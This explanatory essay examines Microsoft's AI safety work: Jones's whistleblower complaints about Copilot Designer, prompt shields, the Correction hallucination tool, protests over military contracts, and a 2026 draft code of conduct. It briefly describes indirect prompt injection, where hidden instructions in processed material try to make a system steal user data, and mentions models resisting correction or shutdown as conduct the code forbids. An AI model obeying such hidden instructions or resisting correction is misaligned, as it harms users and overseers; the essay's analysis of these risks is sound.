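Shane Jones, a Microsoft software engineering lead, had raised concerns about image generation before the Swift images spread. In December 2023 he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. By his account, a manager told him Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it, and he reluctantly did. On March 6, 2024, he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator.

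Jones's letters concerned Copilot Designer, an image generator that Microsoft built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. His most troubling claim, reported by O'Brien (2024) in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, was that the tool added harmful content to harmless requests. When he typed only "car accident", some pictures included a sexually objectified woman. He also listed violence, political bias, and underage drinking and drug use, and he urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer.

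CNBC reproduced his results, Nover reports in *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot*. The tool also produced Disney-branded handguns and a picture of Elsa from *Frozen* in the wreckage of Gaza.

Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's work and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones said the company had at first told him to take his findings to OpenAI, which he did. After the letters became public, Microsoft blocked some terms that had produced offensive pictures, including "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty". It told CNBC it was continuously monitoring the tool and adding controls.

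Blocking a word is quick but crude. Someone designing a campaign poster for either side of the abortion debate could no longer get even a harmless picture. Blocking also does little for Jones's main example, because "car accident" is an ordinary request and the problem was what the tool added to it.

### Bird's argument for layers

Later that month, Bird argued more generally for putting controls around a model. Microsoft was releasing "prompt shields", which try to detect jailbreaks and block them before they reach the model. The shields also look for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material the system processes, for example to make it steal a user's information.

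In *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, Davalos (2024) quotes Bird as saying that Microsoft and OpenAI were building protections into the models. "However, you can't rely on the model alone," Bird said, because jailbreaks are "an inherent weakness of the model technology".

This argument is sound. If no amount of training makes a model impossible to trick, a company that relies on training alone will eventually release something harmful. Bird favors layered defenses for this reason.

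Jones offered some evidence for Bird's view, although he was criticizing her company. He said the core problem lay in OpenAI's model, but that people who made images through ChatGPT did not get the same harmful results because OpenAI had put different safeguards around it. If he was right, guardrails worked well, and Microsoft's were worse than OpenAI's. That strengthens the case against Microsoft in one respect, since its closest partner had already dealt with many of the problems he found.

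But attacks by users do not explain why Jones's harmless requests produced sexual content. A prompt shield looks for suspicious input, and the words "car accident" are not suspicious. Preventing that failure requires checking the finished picture or using a model that does not add sexual content unprompted. Bird was speaking about deliberate attacks, and neither O'Brien nor Nover quotes her on Jones's findings.

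Nover describes a cycle in which people discover what a tool can produce, the company tightens its rules, and people then test the new limits. Some of this is unavoidable, as Bird said of fixing Bing Chat after its release. The problem Jones reported is harder to excuse on those grounds. He was an employee who found it by typing ordinary phrases, and he had been trying for three months to get it fixed when he wrote to the regulator.

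### Correction and the wrong document

Some failures occur without an attacker. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* describes a "hallucination" as a model confidently producing something that conflicts with common sense or has no basis in its source data. In March 2024 the company introduced groundedness detection, which flags such text. Customers then asked what they could do with flagged text besides block it.

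Microsoft's answer, in September 2024, was a preview of a feature called Correction. Katelyn Rothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, explains the process for Microsoft:

1. A developer connects an application to one or more grounding documents, which are the source texts for its answers, and turns Correction on.
2. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts text into categories, compares the draft answer with the documents and highlights the parts they do not support.
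3. If the developer has asked for reasons, the system also explains why it flagged each part.
4. A language model checks the flagged sentence against the document and rewrites it to match. If the document contains nothing relevant, the system may delete the sentence.
5. The user sees only the revised answer.

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that combines several methods to detect hallucinations. One picks out names and similar details, another checks whether a statement follows from a given text, and a third locates the exact words at fault. A decision tree, a series of branching tests, combines the results.

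All of this depends on the document being right. For example, a rail company's chatbot might answer questions from a refund policy that still gives customers 14 days to claim, although the company has extended the deadline to 30. If a customer asked how long she had, the model could draft the reply "You have 30 days to claim" because it had learned the new rule elsewhere. The classifier would flag the number because the document gives 14 days, and the language model would change the reply to "You have 14 days to claim."

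The document fully supports the new answer, but the answer is false. If the customer asked on day 20, she may give up on money the company owes her. Because Correction changes the answer before she sees it, she also never learns that the model's original answer differed from the document. Knowing that might have prompted her to call and check.

Windows Central's *Microsoft unveils new Correction tool to address AI hallucinations* reports that a Microsoft spokesman acknowledged Correction would not solve AI's accuracy problems, but said it would bring answers into line with the grounding documents. The article also includes a warning that people may treat the tool as a safeguard against misinformation and therefore trust false answers more.

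Rothney's post gives some reason for that worry. Rothney wrote that concern about hallucinations had held back the use of AI in fields such as medicine, that Correction "helps to unblock these applications", and that organizations could use it to offer chatbots to their customers "with confidence". A hospital manager who read these claims and missed the spokesman's caveat could easily expect too much of Correction.

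Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, compared removing hallucinations from generative AI to "trying to eliminate hydrogen from water", because they are part of how the technology works. Keyes also thought the tool would create new problems as it solved old ones.

The comparison is a good argument against promises to eliminate hallucinations, but a tool that only reduces them can still be worth having. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, took this position in Euronews' *Microsoft claims new AI correction feature can fix hallucinations*. He thought Correction would probably reduce hallucinations but could not eliminate them, and noted that Microsoft had not said how large the reduction would be.

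According to an early figure in The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, only 0.1 to 1 percent of the targeted inconsistencies remained after correction in the best cases. The figure measures disagreement with the source documents, so the rail company's false answer would count as a success.

### Tests of similar tools

No independent test of Correction appears to be public, but researchers published two tests of similar methods in 2026. Both suggest that rewriting helps but can also do damage.

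*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that checked answers about heart disease against medical guidelines and rewrote the claims it rejected. By the system's own check, at least 96 percent of final answers contained no rejected claims. But an audit of 160 cases found that the system had fully corrected only 38 of 59 real hallucinations. In 15 other cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the rewriting turned it into an error.

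Those 15 cases are worse than a missed hallucination, since the patient or doctor would have been better off without the tool. In the rail example the document was wrong, but in these cases the checker misjudged a correct claim. Keyes predicted that a correction tool would create new problems, and this system did, though the test can't show how often Microsoft's tool makes the same mistake.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared rewriting an unsupported claim with deleting it, using three AI models to judge the results. Rewriting cut the share of answers containing hallucinations by about 28 percentage points according to one judge, 21 according to another and only 1.5 according to the third. Deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting according to all three.

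Deletion can also remove correct information. In one example, it cut a correct detail about the length of a prison sentence along with an unsupported date. Rothney had defended Correction on similar grounds, saying that filtering can leave text incoherent. Readability may justify a few extra errors in a restaurant summary, but a hospital might well prefer an incomplete answer to an incorrect one.

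The same repair looked like a major improvement or a trivial one depending on the judge. This matters for Microsoft's wider approach because Bird's team relies heavily on AI models to score other models' output. The disagreement is a reason to check automated scores against human ones, as Bird's argument for combining the two implies.

Windows Central and Euronews quote Microsoft spokespeople, not Bird, on Correction. Her remark about not relying on the model alone comes closest to defending the tool, but it applies only in part because Correction itself uses a language model to fix the model's mistakes.

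### Who uses the product

A tool that is accurate, polite and hard to trick can still help someone do harm. Bird faced this objection in person in May 2025 at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference.

Two former Microsoft engineers, Hossam Nasr and Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted a session on AI security that Sarah Bird was presenting with Neta Haiby, Microsoft's head of AI security. They belonged to No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign that opposes Microsoft's sales to the Israeli government and military. Nasr shouted, "Sarah, you are whitewashing the crimes of Microsoft in Palestine," and asked how she dared to talk about responsible AI while the company was "fueling the genocide".

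Microsoft muted the livestream and turned the camera away. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Head of AI Security Accidentally Reveals Walmart’s Private AI Plans* records no reply from Bird. As its headline suggests, much of the attention went to Haiby, who accidentally showed the audience private messages about a customer after the protesters left.

The protest followed a February 2025 Associated Press report on a $133 million contract between Microsoft and Israel. The AP found that the Israeli military used Azure to compile information gathered through mass surveillance.

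Shortly before the conference, Microsoft acknowledged supplying AI services to the Israeli military for the war in Gaza, according to Fortune's *Microsoft fires worker who protested company’s deal with Israeli military* (2025). The company said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people there, and nothing to suggest that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct.

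Microsoft based its "no evidence" statement on internal and external reviews but published few details of them. It also conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. The statement is therefore a weak assurance, because some of the evidence would be on those servers.

Microsoft changed its position that September, after the Guardian reported in August that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Following a new review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft kept other business with Israel, including cybersecurity work.

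No filter on prompts or answers would have resolved the issue. Software that transcribes phone calls does the same job for a journalist as for an intelligence agency, and it would score the same on a test for hate speech or accuracy. The customer's purpose differs, and the controls for that are contracts, reviews of customers, and refusals to sell.

Microsoft has controls of this kind. Its Sensitive Uses process led it to turn down the California police department that wanted facial recognition. Microsoft also requires customers of its AI services to follow a code of conduct. So the protesters' objection is stronger against Bird's part of the program than against the program as a whole. Still, the company acted in September only after journalists described a use that its earlier reviews had not found.

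The charge is weaker against Bird personally, because Gizmodo's account does not connect her with the contracts and her job is to build tests and controls. Nasr complained that Bird's work gives the company a good reputation it has not earned, and better guardrails can't resolve that complaint, whether or not it is fair.

### The approach in 2026

Microsoft still builds tests and guardrails into its products and has added more rules for the underlying models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, covers model abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. For each ability it tracks, the company works out how harm might occur and uses that to guide its red-teaming. The general program still covers lesser risks, presumably including Jones's pictures.

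On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for MAI, the family of models it develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the Microsoft AI division, presented the draft.

Microsoft's code aims above all to keep people in meaningful control of AI, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). It forbids models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, or produce sexually explicit content. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

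Unlike a guardrail, the code is meant to shape what the model tries to do. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's close reading, explains that the code takes priority, followed by the policies of "operators" (the organizations that build products on the models) and then the wishes of users. If a model can finish a task only by seriously breaking the code, it should fail at the task.

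By default, text that the model finds in a file or on a web page has no authority. Prompt shields, which work outside the model, were designed to catch attacks that hide instructions in such text. Combining a filter that looks for hidden instructions with a model that ignores them would be a good example of the layered approach Bird argued for in 2024.

Microsoft said in September that it was not yet training models on the code, and that a revised version, due toward the end of 2026, would guide development from 2027. In the draft, Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and does not guarantee how current models behave. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman also called for AI companies to coordinate by "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties", but declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact.

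The code's scope is a more lasting limit. Hennis points out that the code does not cover other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. Copilot Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, so a code with this scope would not have applied to the pictures Jones reported. For such products, Microsoft would still depend on the supplier's training and its own guardrails.

The draft also does little to address the objection Bird heard at Build. It bans some uses outright, but for the rest it makes operators responsible for using the models appropriately, and it leaves their contracts with Microsoft unchanged.
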